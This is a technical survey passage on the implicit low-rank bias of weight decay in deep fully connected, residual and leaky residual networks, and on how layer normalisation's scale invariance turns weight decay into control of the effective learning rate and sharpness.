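For the matrix with singular values 4 and 0 at depth 50, this approximation gives 52.8, and the exact value is 52.9. At large depth, the first term determines the rank, and the second determines which matrix of that rank weight decay favours.

The first term is the weight decay penalty for copying data from layer to layer. In a very deep network, most layers only need to pass their input on. Passing on k dimensions takes a weight matrix with k singular values equal to 1, and its squared entries sum to k. Each layer therefore adds one to the penalty for every dimension it keeps, so the penalty is smaller if the network compresses the data early and expands it again at the end.

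The same reasoning applies to nonlinear networks. Suppose a function splits into two steps, g and then h, with only k numbers passing between them. Jacot builds a fully connected ReLU network that uses a fixed number of layers for g, a fixed number for h, and all the layers in between to copy the k numbers. ReLU leaves non-negative numbers unchanged, so a layer can copy them with a squared weight norm of k. The total squared norm over L layers is kL plus a constant, so the average per layer approaches k as L grows. The smallest possible k is called the bottleneck rank. It is therefore an upper bound on the minimum squared norm per layer needed to represent the function at infinite depth.

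The lower bound comes from considering a single input. Each ReLU unit is either on or off there, so around that input the network acts as a product of L matrices, which is its Jacobian. By the formula for linear networks, the cost per layer therefore cannot fall below the rank of the Jacobian as the depth grows. Jacot conjectures that the limiting cost per layer always equals the bottleneck rank.

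In one of Jacot's experiments, a network with 13 layers of 100 units learned a function of rank 4 with 50 inputs and 50 outputs from 500 examples. The activations in the middle layers had approximately rank 4. The squared weights summed to about 6 per layer, or 78 in total, of which copying four numbers through 13 layers accounts for 52. In a later experiment, Jacot trained networks of many depths on a task of rank 2 and plotted the final sum of squared weights against depth L. The points fell close to the lines 3L + 32, 2L + 34 and L + 25. The slope of each line matched the rank of the weight matrix in the middle of the network.

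Jacot also proved that this bottleneck structure has to appear when the sum of the squared weights is close to its minimum. If that sum is at most kL plus a constant, and the Jacobian has rank k at some input, then the squared distances between the weight matrices and pure copying matrices of rank k add up to a bounded total, however deep the network is. If that total is 30 and there are 100 layers, at least half the layers have a squared distance of 0.6 or less.

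Jacot found the same pattern on a more natural task, training a 25-layer network to predict how a loss would evolve during gradient descent on a high-dimensional vector. Rotating the vector around one particular axis leaves the loss almost unchanged, so two numbers are enough for the prediction. The trained weight matrices had two large singular values in the middle layers, and the network had learned the rotation symmetry without any explicit information about it.

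### When copying is free

With skip connections, a network can copy a vector from layer to layer without adding to the weight decay penalty. Carrying a vector of 256 numbers through 50 layers adds 12,800 to the sum of squared weights in a fully connected network, but nothing in a residual one, whose branch weights can all be zero. Skip connections therefore remove the term that grows with depth and makes the penalty act as a measure of rank.

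Boix-Adsera raises the objection that weight decay on a residual network should not favour low rank at all. In a network made only of residual blocks, weight decay even favours high rank, because a block h + Wh can discard a direction completely only if the squared entries of W sum to at least 1.

Boix-Adsera's answer starts from the matrices at the two ends of the network. An embedding matrix W_e turns the input into the hidden vector, and an unembedding matrix W_u turns the last hidden vector into the output. Neither has a skip connection around it, so both have to pay for each direction they carry. In the linear version of the model the network computes

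A = W_u (I + W_{L,1}W_{L,2}) ⋯ (I + W_{1,1}W_{1,2}) W_e

and the quantity to minimise is

½‖W_u‖² + ½‖W_e‖² + (λ/2) Σ ‖W_{i,j}‖²

Here λ is the price of weights in the blocks relative to weights in the embedding and unembedding. Boix-Adsera proves that, as the number of blocks goes to infinity, the minimum-norm cost of A is a sum over its singular values, and that each singular value σ contributes

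- σ, if σ ≤ λ
- λ(1 + ln(σ/λ)), if σ > λ

The penalty on small singular values is about the same as under the nuclear norm. For large singular values, the penalty increases only slightly as they grow, because the logarithm rises slowly. This is close to rank, which counts every nonzero singular value equally.

The formula comes from following one direction through the network. Suppose the embedding multiplies it by a and the unembedding by b. For a fixed product s = ab, their weight decay penalty ½(a² + b²) is smallest when a = b, where it equals s. If σ is larger than s, the blocks must supply the remaining gain of σ/s.

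A block that multiplies the direction by 1 + m needs two weights whose product is m, and by the same argument their weight decay penalty is λm. Splitting the gain over many blocks gives a smaller total penalty than making it all in one, because the blocks' gains multiply while their penalties add. For a gain of 40, a single block needs m = 39. Ten equal blocks need values of m that add up to 4.46, and a hundred need 3.76. As the number of blocks grows, this sum approaches ln 40 ≈ 3.69.

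The total penalty for the direction is therefore s + λ ln(σ/s), which reaches its minimum of λ(1 + ln(σ/λ)) at s = λ. If σ is smaller than λ, using the blocks would increase the penalty, so the embedding and unembedding produce σ on their own, with a penalty of σ.

A complete proof must also show that rotating directions between layers cannot reduce the weight decay penalty. Two classical inequalities are enough. Weyl's inequality says that the i-th singular value of I + M is at most 1 plus the i-th singular value of M. Horn's inequality says that the product of the k largest singular values of a matrix product is at most the product of the k largest singular values of every factor, multiplied together. Together they limit the singular values that a network with misaligned directions can produce with given weights. Since the penalty for a singular value σ is an increasing and convex function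 of ln σ, the aligned network has the smallest penalty.

The table shows the formula's values for the two matrices from before. These values are comparable only within a row, because λ also changes the units.

| λ | Singular values 1, 1 | Singular values 4, 0 | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 4 | rank two |
| 1 | 2 | 2.39 | rank two |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.47 | rank one |
| 0.001 | 0.0158 | 0.0093 | rank one |

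At λ = 0.1 the rank-one matrix has the lower penalty, although its nuclear norm is twice as large. The embedding and unembedding together carry its direction at a strength of 0.1, which adds 0.1 to the penalty, and the blocks amplify it by a factor of 40, which adds 0.1 × 3.69, for a total of 0.47. For the other matrix, the blocks amplify by a factor of only 10, but in two directions, so the total is 0.66. At λ = 10 using the blocks would increase the penalty, so the penalty is exactly the nuclear norm and is higher for the rank-one matrix. The two penalties are equal at λ ≈ 0.68.

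The formula approaches rank as λ goes to zero, but slowly. If the penalty were exactly proportional to rank, the rank-one matrix would have half the penalty of the other. At λ = 0.001, its penalty is still 59% of the other's.

### Paying to amplify

Boix-Adsera extends the result to residual networks with nonlinear activations. When λ is small, the cost of a function divided by λ ln(1/λ) again lies between its Jacobian rank and its bottleneck rank. The divisor is the amount that one singular value of ordinary size contributes to the cost when λ is small enough for the other terms to be negligible.

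The upper limit is easiest to understand in a ReLU network without bias terms, where multiplying the hidden vector by a positive constant multiplies the output of every later block by the same constant. The network first writes its whole input into the hidden vector at a scale of √λ. The squared weights of the embedding then add up to a multiple of λ, which is negligible next to λ ln(1/λ). The first blocks compute the k bottleneck numbers at this scale, and the middle blocks amplify them from √λ to 1/√λ. Amplifying each number by this factor of 1/λ adds λ ln(1/λ) to the weight decay penalty. The last blocks compute the answer from the amplified numbers, and the unembedding shrinks it to the right size.

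Most of the weight decay penalty comes from the amplification, and this part is proportional to k. Fully connected networks incur a penalty for each dimension they copy, while residual networks incur one for each dimension they amplify. Weight decay can therefore still favour low bottleneck rank even though skip connections provide the identity without a penalty. The lower bound on the penalty follows from Jacot's argument for fully connected networks. The formula for linear networks applies to the network's Jacobian because the network is linear around any one input.

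### Which λ does ordinary weight decay imply?

Ordinary weight decay applies the same penalty coefficient to every weight. In the objective for two-matrix blocks, the coefficient is ½ for the embedding weights and λ/2 for the block weights, so ordinary weight decay corresponds to λ = 1 at any depth.

If each block has a single matrix, h + Wh, then spreading a gain of g over L blocks requires a singular value of about ln(g)/L in each W. The squares of these values sum to (ln g)²/L, which vanishes as L grows. To prevent this, the coefficient of the penalty has to grow with depth, for example as λL Σ‖W_i‖². Setting λL equal to the coefficient ½ on the embedding penalty gives λ = 1/(2L). A different constant in the definition of λ would change the 2 but not the 1/L dependence.

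In this second case, the penalty on a singular value σ is the minimum over s of s + λ(ln(σ/s))². With 50 blocks, ordinary weight decay gives λ = 0.01. The total penalty is then about 0.28 for singular values 1 and 1, and 0.23 for 4 and 0, so weight decay favours the rank-one matrix. With two-matrix blocks, it favours the rank-two matrix, whose penalty is 2 compared with 2.39 for the rank-one matrix, regardless of the number of blocks.

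The feedforward blocks of a transformer have two matrices, so they belong to the case where extra depth does not strengthen the preference for low rank. The comparison is only approximate, since the linear model has no layer normalisation or attention. The linear model also assumes that weight decay applies to the embedding and unembedding. If a training run exempted those two matrices, their product could be any matrix without penalty, and the preference would vanish from the linear model.

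Even with λ fixed at 1, the size of the function matters, because the formula depends on σ only through σ/λ, apart from an overall factor. Multiplying the two example matrices by ten has the same effect as dividing λ by ten. Singular values of 10 and 10 give a penalty of 6.6, while 40 and 0 give 4.7, so the same weight decay on the same network favours the higher rank for small functions and the lower rank for large ones.

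Dai and colleagues had found an earlier form of this dependence on scale. They write a linear residual network as a sum of component networks of different depths, one for each route through the blocks. They prove that the smallest sum of squared weights needed to represent a function approaches that of the shallowest component for small functions, and that of the deepest component, which has no skip connections, for large ones. For example, suppose a network computes u(1 + v)w, where u, v and w are single numbers. Producing 0.01 takes a sum of at least 0.0199, very close to the 0.02 that u and w would need without the block. Producing 1,000 takes at least 281, compared with 300 for a product of three weights with no skip connection.

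### Residual networks that leak

Jacot and Kaiser (2024), in *Hamiltonian Mechanics of Feature Learning*, study networks that lie between the two architectures. A layer of a leaky residual network computes

h_new = (1 − ρL̃) h + ρ W σ(h)

where ρ is the layer's step size, equal to 1/L if there are L equal layers. The parameter L̃, which they call the effective depth, determines how much of the input the skip connection loses. At L̃ = 0 this is an ordinary residual layer. With 50 layers and L̃ = 10, each skip connection passes on 80% of its input. When ρL̃ reaches 1, the skip connection is gone.

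With leakage, the branch has to replace whatever the skip connection loses, so copying activations to the next layer again adds to the weight norm. Let A be the matrix of activations of all training examples at some layer. Jacot and Kaiser define the cost of identity as the smallest sum of squared entries of any matrix W for which Wσ(A) = A. Without bias terms, it equals the rank of A if all the activations are non-negative, and in general it is at least the squared nuclear norm of A divided by the sum of A's squared entries. This ratio is itself a measure of dimension. For the singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, it is 64/22, or about 2.9.

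The other main part of the penalty, which Jacot and Kaiser call kinetic energy, penalises changes in the activations from one layer to the next, so it favours a short path from input to output. The cost of identity favours keeping the activations low-dimensional in as many layers as possible, even if that makes the path longer. The cost of identity has a weight of L̃/2 and the squared rate of change has a weight of 1/(2L̃), so doubling the effective depth L̃ makes the cost of identity four times as important relative to the squared rate of change.

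At large L̃, the network that weight decay prefers therefore compresses its data quickly, changes it slowly through most of the layers, and expands it quickly at the end. It cannot compress the data to zero, because the activations would then be the same for all inputs and the network could only output a constant.

Jacot and Kaiser make this quantitative with a conserved quantity, the kinetic energy minus L̃/2 times the cost of identity, which is the same at every layer of an optimal network. It is analogous to the total energy of a moving body, with the cost of identity as a negative potential energy. Layers with many dimensions must therefore have high kinetic energy. A layer's rate of change is about L̃ times the square root of how much its cost of identity exceeds the bottleneck's. With L̃ = 10 and a 5-dimensional bottleneck, a layer with a cost of identity of 20 has a rate of change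 of about 39. In the bottleneck, the rate does not grow with L̃.

In practice both energies are often infinite and cancel each other, because computing the smallest suitable W involves dividing by singular values close to zero. Jacot and Kaiser's theorem therefore uses stabilised versions of the energies, with a bounded error term.

Jacot and Kaiser tested the theory on a function of known rank. One random network mapped 20 inputs to 5 numbers and a second mapped those to 20 outputs, so the true rank was 5. Leaky networks with 50 layers of width 200 learned this function from 1,000 examples, at effective depths between 4 and 22. Five singular values stood out in the weight matrices of the middle layers. As the effective depth grew, the rank estimated from the conserved quantity approached 5 from below, and the smallest cost of identity approached 5 from above. In a second task, the data passed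 through 6 dimensions and then 3. The trained network had a bottleneck of dimension 3 about 70% of the way through, and a stretch of intermediate dimension near 30%, which may reflect the 6-dimensional step.

Few networks in use have leaky skip connections, but large outputs have the same effect as a leak. If we remove the leak from a leaky network without bias terms and keep the weights, the activations at a fraction p of the way through the network grow by a factor of e^(L̃p). Nothing else changes, because ReLU preserves scale. An ordinary residual network with outputs e^L̃ times larger therefore has the same weights, and the same penalty, as the leaky network. Boix-Adsera's small embeddings have a similar effect. They start the signal at a small scale, so the blocks have to amplify it, and amplifying a direction through the layers is the same task as protecting it from a leak.

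Losses such as cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification and language modelling, reach zero only when the outputs are infinitely large. Jacot and Kaiser conclude that the effective depth, L̃, of an ordinary residual network trained on such a loss increases during training, though slowly. Each unit increase in L̃ requires outputs 2.7 times larger. To match the effective depths of the leaky networks in their test, an ordinary network would need outputs 55 times larger at the lowest depth and about 3.6 billion times larger at the highest. In the test, the bottleneck forms when there is a substantial leak, and Jacot and Kaiser say that such structures are harder to observe without one.

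### Cheapest solutions and trained networks

Every result above about skip connections depends on a penalty on the weights. For fully connected networks, cross-entropy can take the place of that penalty. Jacot trained networks to divide a plane into four classes, and weight decay made little difference to the result. The depth-9 networks left no point where three classes met, which is true of any rank-one function, while the depth-2 networks did have such points. Dai and colleagues caution that cross-entropy might not replace the penalty in non-homogeneous networks, such as residual ones. Cai and colleagues' theorem covers residual networks trained without weight decay, but only in a late phase in which the skip connections no longer matter.

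The minimum-norm solution can also have too low a rank. A function of bottleneck rank one can fit any finite training set by projecting the inputs onto a line without overlaps and then bending the line through all the outputs. Jacot shows that at sufficient depth the minimum-norm fully connected network is therefore nearly rank one, even if the function that generated the data has rank 4. More data makes a rank-one fit harder because the curve must pass through every output. If N outputs fill a k-dimensional region, the length of the shortest such curve grows like N^(1−1/k). With k = 3, a thousand times more examples need a curve a hundred times longer, which requires steeper slopes and larger weights. Jacot therefore expects a range of depths, wider for larger datasets, in which the minimum-norm network has the true rank.

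Gradient descent did not find these rank-one fits in any of Jacot's experiments, even in very deep networks. One possible reason is that training stops at one of the many local minima. Another is that steep functions lie in narrow minima, where gradient descent with a large step size cannot settle.

Solutions of too high a rank were also common. When networks of many depths were trained on a task of rank two, the shallower ones often ended at rank three and deeper ones at rank two. Some even deeper networks ended at rank one without fitting the data, and beyond 25 layers the weights collapsed to zero during training. Jacot was unsure how to avoid solutions of too high a rank, though greater depth seemed to help. In the leaky networks, the bottleneck dimension also varied by 1 or 2 between solutions.

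Linear networks show why training gets stuck. *Representation Costs in Data Science* notes that their minimum-norm cost is not convex at depths above 2. At depth 4, the diagonal matrices with entries (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cost of 4, but their average, with entries (½, ½), has a cost of 5.7, so a straight path between two low-cost matrices can pass through one with a higher cost. In *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* (2023), Wang and Jacot prove that the noise in stochastic gradient descent with weight decay gives training some chance of jumping from a minimum of higher rank to one of lower rank, but no chance of jumping back. Their proof covers linear networks without skip connections.

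There is also some evidence that skip connections weaken the low-rank bias in practice. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) analyses deep classifiers without skip connections, in a simplified model that treats the first layer's features as free variables. Depth alone biases these models towards solutions of lower rank than neural collapse, the symmetric arrangement in which all features of a class coincide and the class means are evenly spread. Earlier experiments mostly found neural collapse, but most of them used residual networks. VGG, a convolutional network and the only architecture close to the simplified model, showed the weakest convergence to neural collapse. The paper suggests that skip connections explain the difference. This is still untested, but it fits with other experiments in which deeper residual networks did not lose effective rank. Networks that also have layer normalisation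 need a separate analysis. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, prove that the solutions with the lowest regularised loss in these networks are approximately collapsed.

Rank may also be the wrong measure of simplicity for residual networks. Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, writes that a notion of rank describes deep fully connected networks at least to a first approximation, but he proposes a different measure for residual ones. In its simplest form, it multiplies the size of each weight by how strongly the output depends on that weight, then sums the results. If the total is small, one can delete most connections with little effect on the output, and a small circuit of logic gates can then approximate the function. Jacot also proves a near-converse for a more complicated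 version of the measure, showing that minimising it finds a circuit with at most about the square of the smallest possible number of gates.

The theorem does not describe ordinary weight decay, because this measure is not the sum of squared weights. But the measure gives a different answer for the identity map, the case that started the objection. The identity on a thousand dimensions has rank one thousand, but as a circuit it needs no gates, only wires that connect each input to its output.

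## How layer normalisation changes the training of weights

Weight decay favours low rank in fully connected and residual networks because low-rank functions can need smaller weights. Layer normalisation breaks the connection between the size of the weights and the function. It discards the length of the vector it receives, so if a weight matrix W feeds straight into it, W and 10W give the same output. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), which introduced RMSNorm, shows that the variant has this property too. The loss then satisfies

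L(cW) = L(W) for every c > 0

and W is scale-invariant: only its direction matters, meaning the ratios between its entries.

### Why gradient steps lengthen the weights

*Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) restates two facts that follow from this equation. Differentiating with respect to c at c = 1 shows that the gradient is perpendicular to W, treated as one long vector, since moving along W leaves the loss unchanged. Differentiating with respect to W shows that the gradient at cW is the gradient at W divided by c, so weights ten times as long have a gradient one tenth as large.

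A plain gradient step is therefore always sideways, and by Pythagoras it makes the weights longer:

‖W_new‖² = ‖W‖² + η²‖∇L(W)‖²

Suppose the weights have length 5, the learning rate η is 0.5, and the gradient would have size 1 if the weights had length 1. At length 5 the gradient has size 0.2, so the step has length 0.1. The weights' length barely changes, from 5 to 5.001, and they turn by 0.1/5 = 0.02 radians. At length 1, the step would have length 0.5 and turn the weights by almost half a radian.

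A small gradient descent step turns the weights W by an angle of about η/‖W‖² times the size the gradient would have at ‖W‖ = 1, where η is the learning rate. The factor η/‖W‖² is the effective learning rate. Adam divides by the size of recent gradients, which cancels one factor of ‖W‖, so its effective learning rate is η/‖W‖. *MuonGS* (2026) attributes both formulas to Van Laarhoven (2017).

Without weight decay, the weights grow during training, which lowers the effective learning rate. If the gradient, measured with the weights rescaled to length 1, stays about the same size, the length of the weights grows like t^(1/4) under gradient descent and like t^(1/2) under Adam. The effective learning rate falls like 1/√t in both cases.

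### Weight decay sets the turning speed

Weight decay counteracts this growth. Let λ be the decay rate, so that each step first multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ (the matching penalty is (λ/2)‖W‖²). Then

‖W_new‖² = (1 − ηλ)²‖W‖² + η²‖∇L(W)‖²

The length stops changing when the shrinkage, about 2ηλ‖W‖², equals the growth, η²‖∇L(W)‖². Dividing both by ‖W‖² and taking the square root gives the angle per step:

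η‖∇L(W)‖ / ‖W‖ ≈ √(2ηλ)

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay rate of 0.0005, the weights turn by 0.01 radian per step, or a little over half a degree. This rate does not depend on the size of the gradient. If all gradients became four times larger, the weights would settle at twice the length and turn as fast as before. *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) derived this value early on, and *Spherical Motion Dynamics* (2020) objected that the early derivations assumed an equilibrium without explaining why training reaches one.

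Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, modelled training as a random walk to derive the equilibrium for other optimisers. For AdamW, a version of Adam that applies the shrinkage directly to the weights, the equilibrium rotation per step is √(2ηλ(1 − β)/(1 + β)), where β sets how much each step averages over past gradients. With η = 0.001, λ = 0.1 and β = 0.9, this is about 0.003 radians. The squared length moves a fraction 2ηλ of the remaining distance to equilibrium at each step, so most of the adjustment takes about 5,000 steps. In an image classifier and a version of the language model GPT-2, the measured rotation of scale-invariant layers converged to the predicted value.

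They then removed the shrinkage, modifying AdamW to keep each neuron's weight vector at a constant length and rotate it by the predicted angle. On web text, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.18 with ordinary weight decay, 3.21 without any, and 3.18 with the modified optimiser. On ImageNet, a small vision transformer reached 72.1% accuracy with ordinary weight decay, 69.3% without any, and 71.3% with the modified optimiser, which rose to 72.5% after light tuning. Controlling the rotation therefore recovers the benefit of weight decay without penalising the size of any weight.

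The derivation assumes that each step is perpendicular to the weights, which is not always true of modern optimisers. Momentum mixes in old gradients, which were perpendicular to older weights. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, found that Muon's updates consistently point outward and lengthen the weights more than a perpendicular step would. Xiao and colleagues give an exact formula for the angle that includes this overlap between the update and the weights. In their Muon runs, the overlap had little direct effect after an early transient, and the learning-rate schedule and the length of the weights explained most of the change in the effective learning rate.

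### What this does to the argument for low rank

If every weight in a network is scale-invariant, dividing the weights by a thousand leaves the function unchanged and divides the weight decay penalty by a million. The penalty can therefore be made arbitrarily small for any function. Since the smallest achievable penalty no longer depends on the function, the formulas in which it approaches rank at large depth or large scale do not apply.

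Under gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, weight decay does not even change the path. If θ is the direction of the weights and w their full vector, then

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) / ‖w‖²

Weight decay changes ‖w‖, and so the speed at which the direction θ moves, but θ passes through the same points in the same order. *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers* (Lyu, Li and Arora, 2022) points out that the final direction is therefore the same with or without weight decay. Any influence of weight decay on the choice of solution must come from the finite step size.

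Weight decay can still lead to low-rank weights under scale invariance. After t steps of gradient descent, the weight matrix is (1 − ηλ)^t times the random starting matrix plus a sum of updates, in which older updates have also shrunk. With ηλ = 0.00005, the starting matrix shrinks to 5% of its original size after 60,000 steps. Random matrices usually have full rank, so the rank can fall once this part has faded, provided the updates span few directions, which depends on the data and the loss.

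### Which weights of a transformer are scale-invariant

In a Pre-Norm transformer, the block h + W_down σ(W_up Norm(h)) does not normalise the output of its MLP branch. Doubling W_down therefore doubles the vector that the branch adds, while h stays the same. If h has length 3 and the branch used to add a vector of length 1, it now adds one of length 2, and the sum generally points in a different direction.

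The network's output stays the same if the embedding and the output matrices of all the branches double together, because every h is then twice as long and the normalisation at the start of each branch and before the final unembedding removes the factor of two. These matrices are scale-invariant only as a group. Their joint gradient is perpendicular to their joint weight vector, but the gradient of a single matrix can point partly along that matrix, so one matrix can grow while another shrinks.

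The other matrices need separate treatment. Attention compares tokens by multiplying two sets of vectors, queries and keys, and mixes a third set, the values.

| Weights in a Pre-Norm transformer | Effect of rescaling |
|---|---|
| Embedding, all W_down, all attention output matrices | None if all change by the same factor |
| W_up | Changes the output, though with ReLU and no bias terms a matching reduction in W_down cancels it |
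| Value matrix | Changes the output, but a matching reduction in the attention output matrix cancels it |
| Query and key matrices | Makes attention more or less concentrated |
| Query and key matrices, each followed by normalisation | None, for each matrix alone |
| Unembedding | Makes the predictions more or less confident |

The fifth row applies to models that add QK-Norm, which normalises queries and keys. The table leaves out the small constant that implementations add to avoid division by zero. The first row does not hold if a model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, because rescaling that matrix then changes the predictions. Under Post-Norm, the skip connection carries a vector of fixed length into each block, so rescaling all the output matrices changes the balance between the skip connection and the branch. Everett also considers placing the normalisation at the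 end of the branch, before the addition, which makes each output matrix scale-invariant on its own.

A normal transformer is therefore far from fully scale-invariant. *Robust Training of Neural Networks Using Scale Invariant Architectures* (2022) had to redesign the attention of the language model BERT to make it exactly invariant, replacing the softmax with ReLU and a normalisation. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) assumes exact invariance in its theory but calls this a strong idealisation. LayerNorm also acts on whole layers, so even where a matrix is scale-invariant, the weights of a single neuron in it are not.

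The effective learning rate still predicts much about how fast weights turn and how the loss changes. Kosson and colleagues found that the weights of GPT-2 without special modifications often turned at close to the predicted rate. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, trained one language model with a decay rate of 0.1 and another with none, and adjusted only the second model's learning rate so that the effective learning rates matched. The two loss curves differed by 0.0048 on average, less than the 0.011 difference that comes from changing the random starting weights. In 26 comparisons across architectures, datasets and optimisers, where they set the weight lengths directly, the median difference was 0.0025.

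Exact invariance cannot be the whole reason. When Liu and colleagues removed QK-Norm and also fixed the learned gains of RMSNorm, the average difference rose from 0.0023 to 0.018, even though fixing the gains makes the model more scale-invariant. They do not identify the mechanism. Their result also does not settle whether weight decay lowers rank in transformers, because it concerns the loss, and models with the same loss can have weights with different singular values.

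### Normalisation and flat minima

Lyu and colleagues found that when a network has both normalisation and weight decay, gradient descent tends to reduce a quantity they call spherical sharpness. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It measures how steeply the loss curves upward around a minimum in the direction where it curves most. Halving the length of scale-invariant weights makes sharpness four times larger, so Lyu and colleagues rescale the weights to length 1 before measuring it.

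Along a direction with curvature a, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηa. If ηa = 1.9, the factor is −0.9, so the weights jump from one side of the minimum to the other but get closer each time. If ηa = 2.1, the factor is −1.1 and the jumps grow. Training is therefore stable only if the effective learning rate is below 2 divided by the spherical sharpness.

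Once a network fits its training data, the gradient is close to zero and weight decay shrinks the weights almost unopposed. As they shrink, the effective learning rate rises until it reaches the stability limit, and the weights begin to jump from one side of the loss valley to the other. The jumps produce larger gradients, which increase the norm of the weights and lower the effective learning rate. The jumps then die down, and the cycle repeats.

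These jumps also push the weights along the valley. A simple example is the loss ½a(y)x², where every point with x = 0 is a minimum and the curvature a(y) varies along the valley. The slope in the y direction is ½a′(y)x². Because x is squared, this slope has the same sign on both sides of the valley, and gradient descent always moves y towards smaller curvature. The slope is zero at x = 0, so y moves only while the jumps keep x away from zero.

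Lyu and colleagues proved that, near a surface of minima, the direction of the weights approximately follows a path that continuously reduces the logarithm of the spherical sharpness. One training step advances the path by a time of ηλ, and in one unit of time the sharpness can fall by a factor of at most e² ≈ 7.4. With ηλ = 0.00005, that is 20,000 steps. The theorem assumes that

- the loss is smooth and invariant to the scale of all the weights together,
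- the minima form a smooth surface from which the loss curves upward in every other direction, with a single steepest direction,
- training uses the whole dataset at each step, ηλ is small enough, and the weights start close to the surface with a small random displacement.

ReLU networks violate the smoothness condition, and standard transformers violate the condition on scale.

For linear regression with normalisation, the sharpness-reducing path ends at the fit with the smallest coefficients. Weight decay would lead to the same fit in an ordinary linear model, but with normalisation it does so because finite steps are unstable. Gradient flow, which has no finite steps, could stop at any perfect fit.

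The main experiment from 2022 trained VGG-11, which has no skip connections, on the CIFAR-10 photographs, using all the training images at every step, a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0005. The network used batch normalisation, which rescales each unit across examples, whereas LayerNorm rescales each example's vector. It fitted every training image after about 680 steps, with a test accuracy of 69.1%. Over the next 47,000 steps, the spherical sharpness kept falling and test accuracy rose to 72.0%. The training loss then became unstable for a time, and test accuracy reached 84.3%. Without weight decay, test accuracy stayed at 66.4%. Without normalisation, it was 56.8% when the network had fitted the data and then fell slightly.

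Smaller decay rates gave smaller gains. On 2,000 of the images, the best accuracy was 48.9% with no decay, 51.1% at 0.00005, 52.5% at 0.0001 and 55.1% at 0.0005. After fitting its training data, a standard ResNet-20, which has skip connections and is only partly scale-invariant, improved from 67.5% to 80.4% as the sharpness of its scale-invariant weights fell. Sharpness and test error fell together in these experiments, but this does not establish that the drop in sharpness caused the drop in error, since removing normalisation or weight decay changes much else about training.

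### From flat minima to low rank

Lyu and colleagues also trained a normalised product UVᵀ to complete a 50 × 50 matrix of rank 2 from 800 of its 2,500 entries. The training loss soon came close to zero, but the error over all entries stayed at 1.12, worse than predicting zero everywhere, which gives an error of 1. From about step 2,000 the spherical sharpness dropped, the gap between the second and third singular values widened, and the error fell to 0.013.

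In this experiment, the low rank appeared only after the model had fitted the data. In ordinary matrix factorisation, by contrast, low rank comes from small initial weights. With normalisation, a tiny UVᵀ gives the same predictions as a large one, so the random starting directions probably affect predictions fully from the first step. Lyu and colleagues list the reason for the delay in low rank as an open question.

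For a product without normalisation, flatness can be measured by the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues. At a perfect fit, each observed entry (i, j) adds 2(‖u_i‖² + ‖v_j‖²) to the trace, where u_i and v_j are rows of U and V. If every row and column has K observed entries, the trace is 2K times the sum of all squared weights, and its smallest possible value for a given matrix is 4K times the nuclear norm. The flattest fit is then the one with the smallest nuclear norm. It often has low rank, but minimising the nuclear norm does not always minimise the rank. Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022) proved in *Flat minima generalize for low-rank matrix recovery* that the flattest fits recover the true low-rank matrix exactly in several problems, including recovery from random measurements. For matrix completion they proved only a weaker form of recovery.

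Gatmiry, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization*, extended the link to a nonlinear network that computes Σ φ(θ_j · x), where each neuron j has trainable weights θ_j and the second layer is fixed. They trained it with label-noise SGD, which adds fresh random noise to the labels at every step and is known to reduce the trace of the Hessian. With a small enough learning rate, the network converges to the flattest perfect fit, where all neurons respond identically to each training example. The feature matrix, with one row per example and one column per neuron, therefore has rank one.

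At a perfect fit with inputs of length 1, the trace is twice the sum of φ′(θ_j · x_i)² over all neurons and examples. Suppose φ(z) = z³ and two neurons must together produce an output of 2. If each contributes 1, the sum of squared slopes is 9 + 9 = 18. If one neuron contributes the full 2, the sum is 22.7. Equal contributions therefore give a flatter solution, and the theorem shows that they are the only optimum.

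The result covers a narrow class of networks:

- They have two layers, a single output and squared loss, with no skip connections or normalisation.
- The activation has strictly positive first and third derivatives, as z³ + z does, or is z³ itself. ReLU does not qualify.
- The training inputs are linearly independent, so there are at most as many examples as input dimensions.

When there were more examples than dimensions, the neurons in the experiments collapsed into a few clusters, which the theorem does not explain. A function with a single output has a bottleneck rank of at most one, so the theorem cannot show whether flatness would favour a low-rank function when there are many outputs.

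This result and the theorem of Lyu and colleagues do not together prove that normalisation leads to low rank. Lyu and colleagues show that the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian falls, whereas Gatmiry and colleagues minimise the trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues. Eigenvalues of 3, 3 and 3 have a smaller maximum than 4, 0 and 0, but a larger sum.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* (2023) provides evidence from larger networks, using a training method that deliberately lowers sharpness by seeking flat minima. The method reduced the rank of features in residual networks, vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, which replace attention with feedforward layers. In a two-layer ReLU network, the rank fell because the method switched off many activations entirely. So flatter minima and lower-rank features can occur together in networks with skip connections and normalisation,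 at least when the training method aims for flatness. These results don't show whether ordinary weight decay lowers sharpness in a transformer enough to have the same effect.

Flatness can also compress features without reducing their rank. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) links sharpness to the local geometry of the features around a perfect fit to the training data. Features can become more compressed by shrinking evenly in every direction, which leaves their effective rank unchanged.

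### Direct results on LayerNorm

Few results from 2025 and 2026 address the implicit bias of LayerNorm directly. Most of the theory assumes exact scale invariance, and the sharpness experiments used batch normalisation.

LayerNorm causes one rank reduction by definition, whatever the weights. Subtracting the mean makes the entries of each vector sum to zero, so before the learned gain and shift, all outputs lie in a space with one dimension fewer. *Dead Directions* (2026) proves that LayerNorm's final outputs never vary along one direction, which is the same for every input and depends on the learned gains, and that RMSNorm has no such direction. For vectors of 768 numbers, this lowers the maximum rank of the output covariance from 768 to 767.

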